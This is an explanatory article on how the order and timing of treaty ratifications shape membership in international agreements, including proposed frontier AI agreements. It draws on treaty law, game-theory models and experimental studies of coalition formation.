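# How the order and timing of ratifications affect who joins international AI agreements

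## How a treaty gains members and takes effect

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement under international law among three or more states. It binds only the states that consent to it. Some join within weeks of the signing ceremony, others take years, and some never join. Supporters of a treaty can influence the order in which states join by choosing which governments to approach first, when to make commitments public, and how many states must join before the treaty binds any of them. Diplomats have faced these choices in treaties on nuclear tests, landmines and the climate. The same choices arise in proposals for agreements on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of developing them.

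The basic rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is itself a treaty. A conference in Vienna adopted the text in May 1969, but the convention needed 35 ratifications and did not take effect until January 1980.

### From an agreed text to a binding duty

Negotiation ends with adoption, the vote or consensus that settles the wording. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, unless they choose a different rule by the same majority. Adoption does not oblige any state to join, so a government can vote for a treaty and never sign it. A few clauses apply from adoption, including those on signature, ratification and entry into force. Negotiators therefore decide how many members a treaty needs before they know which states will join.

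Signature comes next. By signing most modern treaties, a state signals that it intends to seek approval at home, but it does not yet take on the treaty's duties. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. For instance, a state that has signed a treaty to return a set of artworks may not destroy them while its parliament deliberates. A government can end this duty with a notification, and the United States and Israel both sent one concerning the statute of the International Criminal Court. A few treaties let signature alone bind a state.

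Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, explains that the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win domestic approval and pass any laws they need. In the United States, for example, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. Once the legislature approves, the government must still deposit a document, the instrument of ratification, with the treaty's depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the text and records who has joined. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties. Ratification counts from the date of deposit, so a government that has domestic approval can deposit immediately or wait to see what its neighbours do.

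States that did not sign can usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Here "ratification" also covers accession, acceptance and approval unless the difference matters. Some treaties restrict when states may accede, which limits the possible orders of joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows accession only after entry into force, so a state that wants to help bring it into force must sign and then ratify. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General holds an instrument of accession that arrives too early and does not count it until the treaty's conditions for accession are met. The landmine convention of 1997 has no such restriction, and Equatorial Guinea and the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia acceded before it took effect in March 1999.

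A treaty enters into force, and binds the states that have ratified it, once it has the ratifications it requires, known as its entry threshold. If the negotiators set no threshold, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every negotiating state to consent, which gives each one a veto. Drafters of large treaties avoid this by setting their own threshold, which may be a number of states, states that account for a given share of some activity, or a list of named countries. Treaties often take effect only some time after meeting the threshold. The United Nations recorded that the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas met its conditions on 19 September 2025, and the agreement took effect 120 days later, in January 2026.

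Until a treaty meets its threshold for entry into force, a state that has ratified it has little more obligation than one that has only signed. It must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and even this duty lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed. The threshold therefore protects early ratifiers from having to comply alone. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, and a state that joins later is normally bound from the date of its consent.

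A treaty creates no obligations for states outside it unless they consent. A holdout is a state that, for any reason, stays outside an agreement whose supporters want it to join. It may object to the text, be waiting for a better offer, or simply have a slow legislature.

Members can also leave, either on the treaty's terms or with the agreement of all parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 55, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, so a state that joined because it counted on a threshold of forty members may later be bound alongside only thirty others.

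Exit terms also affect the decision to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long, and members would need to be able to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites. A quick exit makes joining early less risky, but it also means other governments can infer less from an early commitment, since the state that made it can soon leave.

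### Applying a treaty before it is in force

A threshold can take years to meet, and states sometimes want a treaty to operate sooner. Article 25 allows them to apply all or part of it provisionally, if the treaty provides for this or the states otherwise agree to it. The 2003 handbook stresses that this decision is voluntary. However, the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concludes that provisional application creates a binding obligation to apply the treaty, unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise. The United Nations General Assembly took note of the Guide in December 2021. Ending provisional application is still easier than leaving a treaty in force, because a state can normally do so by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

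The commission mentions urgency and the wish to build trust as reasons for applying a treaty provisionally. Britain and the European Union, for example, signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021 until the end of April.

Provisional application can also change what it means to join early. The landmine convention lets a state declare, when it ratifies, that it will observe the central ban at once, so that an early ratification has practical effect before the threshold is met. The 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining reversed the usual default. States that had consented to its adoption in the General Assembly applied it provisionally from 16 November 1994 unless they notified the depositary that they would not. For the International Jute Study Group of 2001, notices of provisional application counted towards the threshold of 60 per cent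 of the jute trade, so a government could help bring the arrangement into force before definitively accepting it.

The International Law Commission says that provisional application neither replaces entry into force nor offers a way around domestic procedures, although it also records commodity agreements that never entered into force and were applied provisionally past their original end dates. A state that declares provisional application on its own is in a weaker legal position. When Syria did this in 2013 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no clause on provisional application, no party objected. The commission cites the case as an example, yet its own guideline requires the other states to accept such a declaration expressly rather than by silence.

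### Declarations without ratification

Governments make many international commitments without treaties, through joint declarations, codes of conduct and memorandums of understanding that they do not intend to be legally binding. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety is one example, whereas the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty.

A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The International Law Commission's drafting committee has been working on the distinction between treaties and non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, by the committee's chair (Fife, 2026), describes a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that does not, as such, create rights or obligations under international law. To keep the two distinct, the committee chose to say that non-binding agreements have "participants" rather than "parties",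 and that states "adopt" them rather than "conclude" them.

Whether a text is legally binding depends on the participants' intention. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026), an account by an assistant to the commission's Russian member, reports that the commission provisionally adopted wording under which an express statement that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to establish that intention. The wording includes "normally" because other clauses, such as one on settling disputes, may suggest that the participants intended to be bound. A text can also be partly binding. The Yaoundé Code of Conduct, which came up in the commission's work on piracy, is expressly non-binding except for a single provision on mutual assistance. The commission has not yet drafted its list of other signs of intention, so it is still unsettled how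 to classify texts that lack an express statement.

Supporters can sequence endorsements of a declaration much as they sequence ratifications of a treaty, by securing a respected government's endorsement first or by holding several back to publish together at a summit. But governments have no instrument to deposit and usually no threshold to meet, so one government's refusal does not prevent the others from going ahead. Endorsement also demands less of a government than ratification does, and it creates no Article 18 duty to avoid undermining the text. Santalova notes that members of the commission discussed non-binding agreements as an intermediate step towards a treaty. Even when a declaration is such a step, a government's early endorsement is weak evidence that it will ratify early, because it still has to make the harder domestic decisions.

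### Five states and four ratifications

A state is pivotal if a treaty cannot meet its entry threshold without it, given which other states have already joined or refused. For example, suppose that five states, A to E, negotiate a treaty that enters into force once four of them have ratified it. All five count equally, and the eventual members are always A, B, C and D.

| Events so far | Ratifications | Undecided states | Pivotal among the undecided |
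|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C ratify; E refuses | 3 | D | D |
| B, C and D ratify; E refuses | 3 | A | A |
| A, B and C ratify; E has not decided | 3 | D and E | Neither |
| E refuses before anyone ratifies | 0 | A, B, C and D | All four |

When A, B and C have ratified and E has refused, D is in a strong bargaining position. Three governments have already spent political effort at home, and their treaty cannot enter into force until D ratifies. In return for joining, D can ask for a side payment, which may be money, technology, market access or some other concession. If B, C and D had ratified first, A could have made the same demand. The two cases differ only in the order of ratification, since both states' size and interests and the final list of members are the same.

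E's behaviour matters as much as the ratifications do. While E is undecided, supporters can respond to a demand from D by turning to E, so D has little bargaining power. D would benefit if E publicly refused. If E refuses early, all four other states become indispensable before any of them has acted. Each state that then ratifies has little left to withhold, and bargaining power passes to those still outside. A supporter planning the campaign would therefore want to know which states are likely to refuse, and when they will say so, before asking any state to ratify. If the threshold were based on shares or named states, some countries would be pivotal from the start, whatever the order of ratification.

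### Whether early commitments cause later ones

Suppose now that A ratified this treaty in March and D in September. The order alone does not show that A persuaded D. A may have done so, by showing that the treaty was workable or by bringing the threshold within reach. But D may have planned a September vote all along, or an accident or scandal in the spring could have prompted both parliaments to act, with A's simply acting faster. A may also have ratified because it already expected D to follow, in which case the later state influenced the earlier one.

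Eager states tend to ratify first because they have the most to gain or the least to change, and supporters tend to approach them first for the same reason. A list of ratification dates would therefore show willing states followed by reluctant ones even if no government paid attention to the others, so the order alone can't establish that early commitments cause later ones. To find A's effect, we would need to know what D would have done if A had held back, and treaty records can't show this. Laboratory experiments can come closer because the experimenter can decide at random who moves first, though the players are not governments. Historians have to look for specific evidence of influence, such as a parliament that made its approval conditional on another state's ratification, or a government that changed its position after a particular ratification and gave that as its reason.

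## When one state's decision to join changes another's

When a state joins an agreement, the states still outside may become more or less willing to join, depending largely on who gets the benefits. Suppose that some governments limit the computing power their companies use to train AI, and that the limits make a disaster affecting every country less likely. Each new member makes the countries outside the agreement safer too, so their governments may see little reason to accept limits of their own. Suppose instead that members recognise one another's safety certificates, so that a company with a certificate from one member can sell in all of them. Companies from outside lack this access, and it becomes more valuable with every government that joins, so a government that saw no point in joining when there were few members may be eager to join once there are many.

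### Why a state might hurry to refuse

A lower risk of global disaster is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. This gives states an incentive to free-ride by benefiting from others' restraint without accepting the same restraint.

McEvoy's *Not It* uses a simple model to work out who should join when the parties decide one after another. Each of n identical states either contributes to a public good or does not. Contributing costs a state c and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit b. Each state also receives a fixed payoff A, whatever the others do. The cost c is larger than b, so no state would contribute by itself. But c is smaller than nb, so all the states would be better off if everyone contributed.

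If s states join the agreement and contribute, the payoffs are:

- for a member, A + bs − c
- for a non-member, A + bs

For any given number of members, a state outside the agreement does better than a member by c. Members still do at least as well as they would with no agreement if A + bs − c is at least A, which means s must be at least c/b. The smallest profitable coalition is therefore c/b, rounded up to a whole number. If b is 3 and c is 7, c/b is about 2.3, so two members would each lose 1 by contributing, while three would each gain 2. McEvoy sets the entry threshold at the size of the smallest profitable coalition. If fewer states join, the agreement lapses and nobody contributes.

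Economists often judge whether a coalition will last by two conditions that d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed in 1983 for price-fixing cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In McEvoy's model, only the smallest profitable coalition meets both conditions. Suppose the threshold is three and five states have joined. A state that left would save its cost of 7 and lose only the benefit of 3 from its own contribution, since the other four would carry on. So a coalition of five is not internally stable. A coalition of three is internally stable because a departure would end the agreement and reduce the departing state's payoff from A + 2 to A. It is also externally stable because a fourth member would pay 7 for an extra benefit of 3.

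A state in this model therefore gains by joining only if it is pivotal, so the order of decisions matters. Suppose ten states face a threshold of three, and each decides once, in public. The first state can safely refuse, because nine others remain and the agreement needs only three of them. The next six can refuse for the same reason. Each of the last three is then pivotal, and does better by joining than by letting the agreement fail. In the model, then, the first seven refuse and the last three join. The agreement has three members whoever goes first, but the order determines which states take on its obligations.

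An early refusal puts pressure on the other states to join, as E's did in the five-state example. An early commitment reduces that pressure, because once one state has joined, the agreement needs only two of the other nine. This reasoning depends on refusals being final. If a government could easily reverse its refusal, the others might also refuse and wait for it to join.

Governments rarely have to refuse a treaty explicitly, since they can just not ratify it. McEvoy points to the World Health Organization as an exception, because its new regulations bind every member that does not reject them. He also describes an alternative to explicit refusal, in which a state that hopes to free-ride says nothing and waits for others to meet the threshold. A silent state can still join later, but it puts less pressure on the others than a state that refuses, because they can still hope it will join.

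Other models also predict small agreements. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews about three decades of this research. In the founding models of the early 1990s, only two or three countries would typically join an environmental agreement without additional incentives. In a common version, at most four countries join, however many there are. The review also covers Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), who found larger stable agreements among countries that differ from one another, but only when the members included countries that could contribute little.

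In a four-country example by Grabisch and colleagues, one country's incentive to join changes as others join. Countries 1, 2 and 3 suffer from pollution and country 4 does not. If only country 1 has joined, joining raises country 3's payoff from 1.569 to 1.779. But if countries 1 and 2 have both joined, joining lowers country 3's payoff from 2.557 to 2.414.

### McEvoy's experiment

McEvoy tested his prediction on 80 students, who played for cash in groups of ten. In each round, every student had 60 seconds to agree or refuse to "produce" one unit of an unnamed product. A screen showed how many of the other nine had agreed, refused or not yet decided. Each student could decide only once per round, and anyone who ran out of time counted as refusing. If two students decided in the same second, the software recorded only the first decision and let the other reconsider. McEvoy reshuffled the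 groups after each of the 13 rounds so that students could not build reputations.

Half the students played a version in which it cost 7 experimental dollars to produce (ten were worth one US dollar) and the threshold was three. If exactly three students agreed, they earned 10 each and the other seven earned 17 each. For the other half, it cost 15.08 to produce and the threshold was six. If exactly six agreed, they earned about 11 each and the other four earned 26 each. In both versions, everyone earned 8 if the coalition failed. There were 52 group observations for each version.

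| | Threshold of three | Threshold of six |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted order | First seven refuse, last three join | First four refuse, last six join |
| Trials in which a coalition formed | 96.2% | 61.5% |
| Average members when one formed | 4.26 | 6.19 |
| Coalitions with exactly the threshold number | 30% | 88% |
| Coalitions that formed only on the tenth decision | 4% | 41% |
| Trials that matched the prediction exactly | 0 | 4 |

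When the threshold was three, the students reversed the predicted order. Most of the first four decisions were to join, and most of the last six were to refuse. Students who wanted to free-ride could wait for others to volunteer, and enough nearly always did. Seventy percent of the coalitions had more members than they needed, although each surplus member lost 4 by joining.

Students rushed to refuse when the threshold was six, with at least half refusing in each of the first four positions. In 38.5% of trials, at least five students refused and the coalition failed. A student whose refusal made the coalition fail gave up about 3 experimental dollars, or 30 US cents, and cut each free-rider's earnings from 26 experimental dollars to 8. McEvoy suggests that some students may have accepted a small loss to stop others from free-riding, though he could not tell from his design whether they did.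 A government facing a much larger loss might behave differently, but governments also have voters who dislike paying for other countries.

Contrary to the model, McEvoy found that when refusing was the more profitable choice, students facing the higher threshold were more likely to join if more people had already joined. The effect was not statistically significant with the lower threshold. The higher-threshold result resembles earlier experiments in which people cooperated if others had done so, and it suggests that early commitments can encourage others to join even when free-riding is more profitable. However, McEvoy did not assign the order at random, so students who acted late may have differed from those who acted early.

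The two versions also differed in cost and threshold, so McEvoy could not tell which difference caused the extra failures. *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) partly answers this. It reports the same two versions and two others, in which members could cheat after joining and shared the cost of inspections. These two had identical costs, but one required six members and the other required all ten. Coalitions formed in 53.8% of trials with the threshold of six and in 88.5% with the threshold of ten.

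A higher threshold therefore does not always make failure more likely. When the agreement needs everyone, nobody can free-ride by staying out, because any refusal ends it. The students could not talk to one another, though, so unlike D in the five-state example, none of them could demand a payment for joining.

### How membership can tip

Where joining becomes more attractive as membership grows, one state's decision can set off a chain of others. The standard model comes from the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which uses the example of a riot. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join before joining too. The abstract describes it as the point where the person's net benefits begin to exceed the net costs. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called instigators, will riot even if nobody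 else does. He assigned a threshold of 100% to people who would never join.

The same idea applies to states. A state's joining threshold is the number of other members the treaty must have before joining is worthwhile for that state. This threshold differs from state to state, unlike the treaty's entry threshold.

Suppose ten states have joining thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with a threshold of 0 joins by itself. That one member is enough for the state with a threshold of 1 to join. With two members, the next state joins, and so on until all ten have joined.

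If the state that needed one other member becomes slightly more cautious and needs two, the state with a threshold of 0 still joins. Every other state now needs at least two members and sees only one, so no others join. Membership falls from ten to one, even though the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. This example is a smaller version of Granovetter's, which had a crowd of 100.

The effect of a change depends on where it falls in the chain:

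| Change to the original ten thresholds | Final members |
|---|---|
| None (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9) | 10 |
| The state at 0 moves to 1 | 0 |
| The state at 1 moves to 2 | 1 |
| The state at 5 moves to 6 | 5 |
| The state at 9 moves to 10 | 9 |

In the third row, only one state joins, but eight of the nine that stay out are exactly as willing to join as they were when everyone joined. An observer could easily mistake this outcome for widespread opposition. Any one additional member would restart the chain. For example, if a change of government led the most reluctant state to join, there would be two members. Both states with a threshold of 2 would then join, followed by all the rest.

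With these thresholds, membership is stable at one state, because no other state wants to join, and at ten, because none wants to leave. Thomas Schelling studied a similar model at about the same time as Granovetter, and according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that there may be several such equilibria. The tipping point between the two equilibria here is two members, because once membership reaches two it will grow to ten.

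Real decisions are less predictable, which may make chains less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. In the ten-state example, a government that joined for some unrelated domestic reason could fill the gap that stopped the chain. A table like the one above is therefore weak evidence that a single cautious state will ruin a treaty campaign. The table also depends on knowing the thresholds, and governments have reasons to exaggerate theirs if they expect others to offer them something for joining.

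### When the order of joining changes the outcome

Granovetter's model is a natural way to think about momentum. In the model, if states can reconsider whenever membership grows, and no state ever leaves, the order in which they decide does not affect the final membership, so the model gives less support to careful sequencing than it seems to.

To see why, take the states that join under one timetable, listed in the order they joined, and suppose the same states decide under a different timetable. The first state on the list needed no other members, so it will join as soon as its turn comes. The second needed at most the first, so it will join at its next opportunity after that. Each later state likewise needed at most those listed before it, so it will join too. Every state that joins under the first timetable therefore joins under the second, and by the same reasoning the reverse is true.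 If the most reluctant state is asked first, it will decline, but it will still join later if enough other states do.

This remains true if states care about which countries have joined as well as how many. It fails if a new member makes another state less willing to join, or if a state loses the chance to reconsider.

Order matters most obviously when states can decide only once. Suppose the ten states with thresholds from 0 to 9 decide this way. If they decide from the most willing to the least willing, all ten join. If they decide in the opposite order, the first nine refuse because no one has joined yet, and only the last one joins. Few refusals are this final, since a parliament that votes a treaty down can usually vote again, but a government that has campaigned against a treaty may find it hard to reverse its position.

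A deadline can have a similar effect. Suppose each state considers the treaty once a year, every year in the same order, from least willing to most willing. Only one state joins each year, so full membership takes ten years. If the treaty closes to new members after three years, it has three members. With the opposite order, all ten would have joined in the first year. AI changes so quickly that a delay of several years may matter even without a formal deadline.

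Order can also matter if supporters offer different terms to states they approach at different times, or if governments learn something about the treaty from who has already joined.

Order can also matter because of free-riding, since a new member can make others less willing to join. This happens in the four-country example from Grabisch and colleagues when leaving has a cost, for instance damage to a country's reputation. With no cost of leaving, the process always ends with two of the three countries that suffer from pollution as members. If leaving costs at least 1.424, no country that has joined wants to leave, and the result depends on who joined first. If country 1, 2 or 3 joins first, one more of those three joins and the process stops. If country 4 joins first, the other three follow.

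Country 4 makes this difference although it suffers no harm from pollution. The members choose their cuts together, so when a vulnerable country joins, the existing members cut further to protect it. If country 4 is already a member, one more country makes those extra cuts, and joining becomes worthwhile for all three of the others. Without compensation, country 4's own payoff falls from 4.5 to 3.076. Grabisch and colleagues divide the gains so that it again receives 4.5, and the other three are still better off. The example uses one set of chosen numbers, and country 4 starts the process less than a fifth of the time. But it shows that a country with little interest in a treaty's aims can be a valuable first member if it can count on compensation and would lose by leaving.

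### Whether groups choose an agreement that can tip

Negotiators can sometimes choose whether an agreement will be prone to free-riding or capable of tipping. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, working paper 2015, journal article 2017) tests whether groups make this choice well.

In one experiment, groups of five voted on which of two games to play. One was a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player earns more by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would earn more if everyone contributed. The other was a tipping game, in which a player earns more by contributing once enough others do.

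The games differ mainly in what a non-contributor receives from each contribution by others, which is the full benefit b in the prisoners' dilemma and a smaller amount, α, in the tipping game. When m others contribute in the tipping game, a contributor receives b(m + 1) − c − d, where d is any additional cost of running the agreement this way, and a non-contributor receives αm. Contributing is therefore better when m is greater than (c + d − b)/(b − α), which is the tipping point. Restricting trade with non-members is one way to reduce α.

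Barrett and Dannenberg set b at 2, c at 5 and α at 0, and added 5 to every payoff so that nobody could lose money. They tried the tipping game with no additional cost (d = 0) and with an additional cost of 2. The tipping points were 1.5 and 2.5, so a player needed two or three of the other four to contribute. The payoffs, in tokens worth ten euro cents each, were:

| Number of other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
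|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prisoners' dilemma: do not contribute | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tipping game, no additional cost: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Tipping game, additional cost of 2: contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Either tipping game: do not contribute | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The players were students at the University of Magdeburg. Forty groups chose between the prisoners' dilemma and the tipping game, which carried the additional cost for twenty of the groups. Each group chose by public majority vote and then played the chosen game for five rounds. It did this four times with the same members. Players decided simultaneously within each round, so the experiment concerns the choice of rules rather than the order of joining.

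When the tipping game had no additional cost, 11 of the 20 groups chose it at the first vote. The other nine chose the prisoners' dilemma, then switched to the tipping game at the second vote, and no group switched back. Contributions in the tipping game were at or near 100% throughout, compared with an average of 21% when the nine groups played the prisoners' dilemma.

The additional cost greatly changed the voting. All 20 groups began with the prisoners' dilemma, where full cooperation would have paid each player 10 tokens a round, compared with 8 in the tipping game. But contributions averaged only 39% in the first phase and had fallen to 10% by the last. Even so, only nine groups chose the tipping game at the final vote, and ten never tried it. In the last phase, players in the tipping game earned an average of 7.5 tokens a round, compared with 5.5 in the prisoners' dilemma.

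Groups that cooperated better in the prisoners' dilemma were less likely to leave it for the tipping game, so moderate success kept them in the game that paid less. After the experiment, 82% of players in groups that had never tried the tipping game said they would recommend the prisoners' dilemma to a new group.

The groups chose their own games, so the ones that switched may have had more capable or trusting members. Barrett and Dannenberg checked this by looking at players who voted for the prisoners' dilemma but lost the vote. In the final phase, these players earned an average of 7.3 tokens in the tipping game, whereas players who voted for the prisoners' dilemma and got it earned 5.6. The other groups would therefore probably have gained by switching, though this comparison doesn't prove it.

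Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel in the history of oil pollution at sea. For more than fifty years, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged, but the limits were hard to monitor. In the 1970s they switched to a more expensive rule that required tankers to keep oil separate from ballast water. Ports could refuse entry to ships that did not comply, so the standard became more attractive to shipowners as more ports adopted it. Nearly all oil tankers now meet it. The parallel is plausible, but there is no comparison group of governments that adopted that rule earlier.

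Another 20 groups had to play both the prisoners' dilemma and the costlier tipping game before they could vote. The experience made most of them more willing to choose the tipping game. Fifteen chose it at least once in their two votes, compared with only two of the earlier 20 groups in their first two votes. The five that never chose it had all failed to coordinate when they first played it.

No group had failed in this way when a vote came first. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest this is because a public vote for the tipping game signals an intention to contribute. When a majority of three voted for it, the other two players could infer that enough people would probably contribute to make contributing worthwhile for them too. The groups without a vote had no such signal, but they also had not chosen their game, which may have made them less committed to it.

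## Choosing which states to approach first

Supporters of a treaty often start with the governments that already agree with them, which can backfire if other governments refuse to join alongside one of those governments. When the United States assembled a coalition against Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Israel appeared to be its strongest ally in the region. But several Arab governments might have stayed away from a coalition that formally included Israel, so the United States left Israel out and started with other countries. The example comes from the Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers* (2009), which adapts an article by Harvard Business School professor James Sebenius.

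### Working backwards from the hardest state

Sebenius recommends planning a coalition in reverse. The organiser lists every party that might join and works out what each wants, what each would do without a deal, and who influences whom. It then picks the party hardest to persuade and asks which earlier agreements would make that party most likely to accept. It repeats the question for the parties to those earlier agreements until it reaches a party it can approach now.

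Suppose an organiser most needs state D to join. D usually follows C on security matters, and C will not join before B does. The organiser should then approach B, C and D in that order, even if A, a friendly state, would join immediately. If A and D are rivals, A's early membership could discourage D from joining.

Lax and Sebenius describe several ways in which an early agreement can help with a later one. Some governments defer to another's judgement, so recruiting that one may bring in several. A new member can also lobby its neighbours or contribute money. And each recruit can worsen the alternatives of those still outside. Suppose state D would prefer a looser agreement with B and C. It can hold out for that agreement while B and C are undecided, but once they have joined the stricter one, D's alternative to joining is to be alone.

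An organiser can also use the order of talks to keep opponents from coordinating. If the organiser approaches five reluctant governments privately, one at a time, each may believe that the other four are content. Had they known of each other's doubts, they might have blocked the agreement together. This tactic is risky for a treaty that needs lasting trust, because the governments will probably discuss the talks with each other eventually.

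The Program on Negotiation also warns against the rule that negotiators should settle matters at home before going abroad. President George H. W. Bush sought support abroad first in 1990. The United Nations Security Council authorised force against Iraq on 29 November, by twelve votes to two with China abstaining, and Congress did not vote until January 1991. The Senate approved the use of force by 52 votes to 47. The margin was so small that an earlier vote might well have failed, although many other things besides the Security Council's decision happened in the meantime.

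Leaving Israel out caused a problem in January 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities, apparently hoping that Israel would retaliate and split the coalition. The United States pressed Israel not to respond, and Israel held back. An organiser who leaves a divisive ally out of a coalition therefore still needs that ally's cooperation for as long as the coalition lasts.

### The price of each recruit

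States that join an agreement early risk that no one will follow. A small example shows the cost of removing that risk. States X, Y and Z are considering an agreement that becomes more valuable as more states join. For each state, joining is worth −6 alone, −2 with one partner and +2 with both, while staying out is worth 0.

The organiser must pay 6 to X to make sure that it joins whatever the others do. Y then has at least one partner, so a payment of 2 is enough. Z joins without payment because it sees that two states are already members, so the organiser pays 8 in total. Including these payments, X ends up with 8, Y with 4 and Z with 2, so a state does better by being asked early. In McEvoy's free-riding model, by contrast, the states that decided first did best by refusing.

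The payments compensate for uncertainty about whether the others will join, not for a lasting loss, since all three states each gain 2 once everyone is in. If X were certain that Y and Z would follow, it would join without payment. X has some reason to expect them to follow, because once it has joined, Y can work out that Z would gain by completing the group. But X has to trust Y's reasoning and its own estimates of what the others want, and those estimates could turn out wrong if the government changes in Y or Z.

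A cheaper method is to promise compensation only if other states fail to join. A state that joins alone would receive 6, and if only two join, each would receive 2. If all three join, the organiser pays nothing. The promise works only if the states believe that the organiser would pay.

A rule that binds nobody until all three states have joined removes the need for payments or promises. No state can end up with −6 or −2, so each can ratify without knowing what the others will do. But because the agreement needs all three ratifications to take effect, any of the states may demand a side payment.

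The best order of payments depends on how the states differ. In the table below, a cautious Z would lose 9 by joining alone and 5 by joining with one partner, but would gain 2 by joining with both. An influential Z is worth as much to X and Y as two ordinary partners.

| Type of state Z | Total cost if Z goes first | Total cost if Z goes last |
|---|---|---|
| Same as X and Y | 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 | 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 |
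| Cautious | 9 + 2 + 0 = 11 | 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 |
| Influential | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 |
| Cautious and influential | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 | 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 |

It makes sense to leave a reluctant state with little influence until last, when the other members have made joining attractive. It can be worth paying heavily to recruit a state first if its membership would persuade the others. The hardest cases are cautious, influential states, as the United States and China would be in many proposed agreements on frontier AI. With these numbers, it is slightly cheaper to leave such a state until last, but it would be cheaper to start with it if it lost only 7 by joining alone.

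All of this assumes that joining becomes more attractive as membership grows. If states can benefit from the agreement without joining, a campaign that starts with the most willing states can stall once they have joined.

### What others learn from a sceptic

Governments can also treat earlier decisions as evidence about whether a treaty is any good. A state with a record of refusing treaties provides more evidence by joining than one that joins nearly everything, because the more selective state probably would have refused if it had found a serious flaw.

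Suppose a treaty is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and two governments, an enthusiast and a sceptic, study it before deciding whether to join. The enthusiast joins 95% of sound treaties and 85% of flawed ones. The sceptic joins 60% of sound treaties and 10% of flawed ones.

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it joins | 90% | 35% |
| Chance that the treaty is sound if it joins | 53% | 86% |
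| Chance that the treaty is sound if it refuses | 25% | 31% |

The 86% comes from dividing 60 by the sum of 60 and 10. An observer who began at 50% should be fairly confident in the treaty after the sceptic joins, but would learn almost nothing from the enthusiast joining.

This favours approaching the sceptic first, but the sceptic will probably refuse, and a refusal lowers the observer's confidence from 50% to 31%. An organiser can reduce the damage by sounding out the sceptic privately and announcing only a positive answer. But observers who know about this practice may start to read silence as a refusal.

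A sceptic's consent also means less if the organiser offered something in return, because other governments can't tell whether the sceptic changed its mind about the treaty or just liked the offer. Similarly, ten governments that joined because a powerful ally did provide little more evidence about the treaty than the ally alone. A state that is approached first may also infer that the organiser needs it badly, and demand more in return for joining.

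### Differences in bargaining strength

A state can be hard to recruit because it dislikes the treaty or because it is good at bargaining. Münster and Reisinger (2026), in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, study parties that differ only in bargaining strength. In their model, an organiser negotiates with two parties, one after the other. Each agreement settles a decision, such as a quantity to trade, and a payment in either direction. In each negotiation, one side makes a single offer, which the other accepts or rejects. A stronger party is more likely to be the one making the offer, and nobody can reopen an agreement later.

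Their main result is that the three players' combined gains are highest when the organiser deals with the stronger party first. The organiser keeps only part of the gains from its second negotiation, so it considers only that part during the first. Suppose a change to the first agreement would add 10 to the gains from the second. An organiser that expects to keep 80% of those gains would count 8 of the 10, while one that expects to keep 20% would count only 2. The organiser can expect a larger share if it leaves the weaker party until last, which brings the first agreement closer to what is best for all three.

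The organiser may still prefer to start with the weaker party if each party benefits from the other's agreement. To see why, suppose membership is worth 10 to a party that joins alone and 14 to each party if both join. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that the strong party always makes the offer and the weak one never does.

- If the organiser starts with the weak party, it can charge 14, because the weak party expects the strong one to join afterwards. The strong party then joins on terms that leave the organiser nothing more. The organiser ends with 14.
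- If the organiser starts with the strong party, it can expect to charge the weak one 14 later. But the strong party knows that the organiser could get only 10 if their talks failed, so it demands 4 for joining. The organiser ends with 10.

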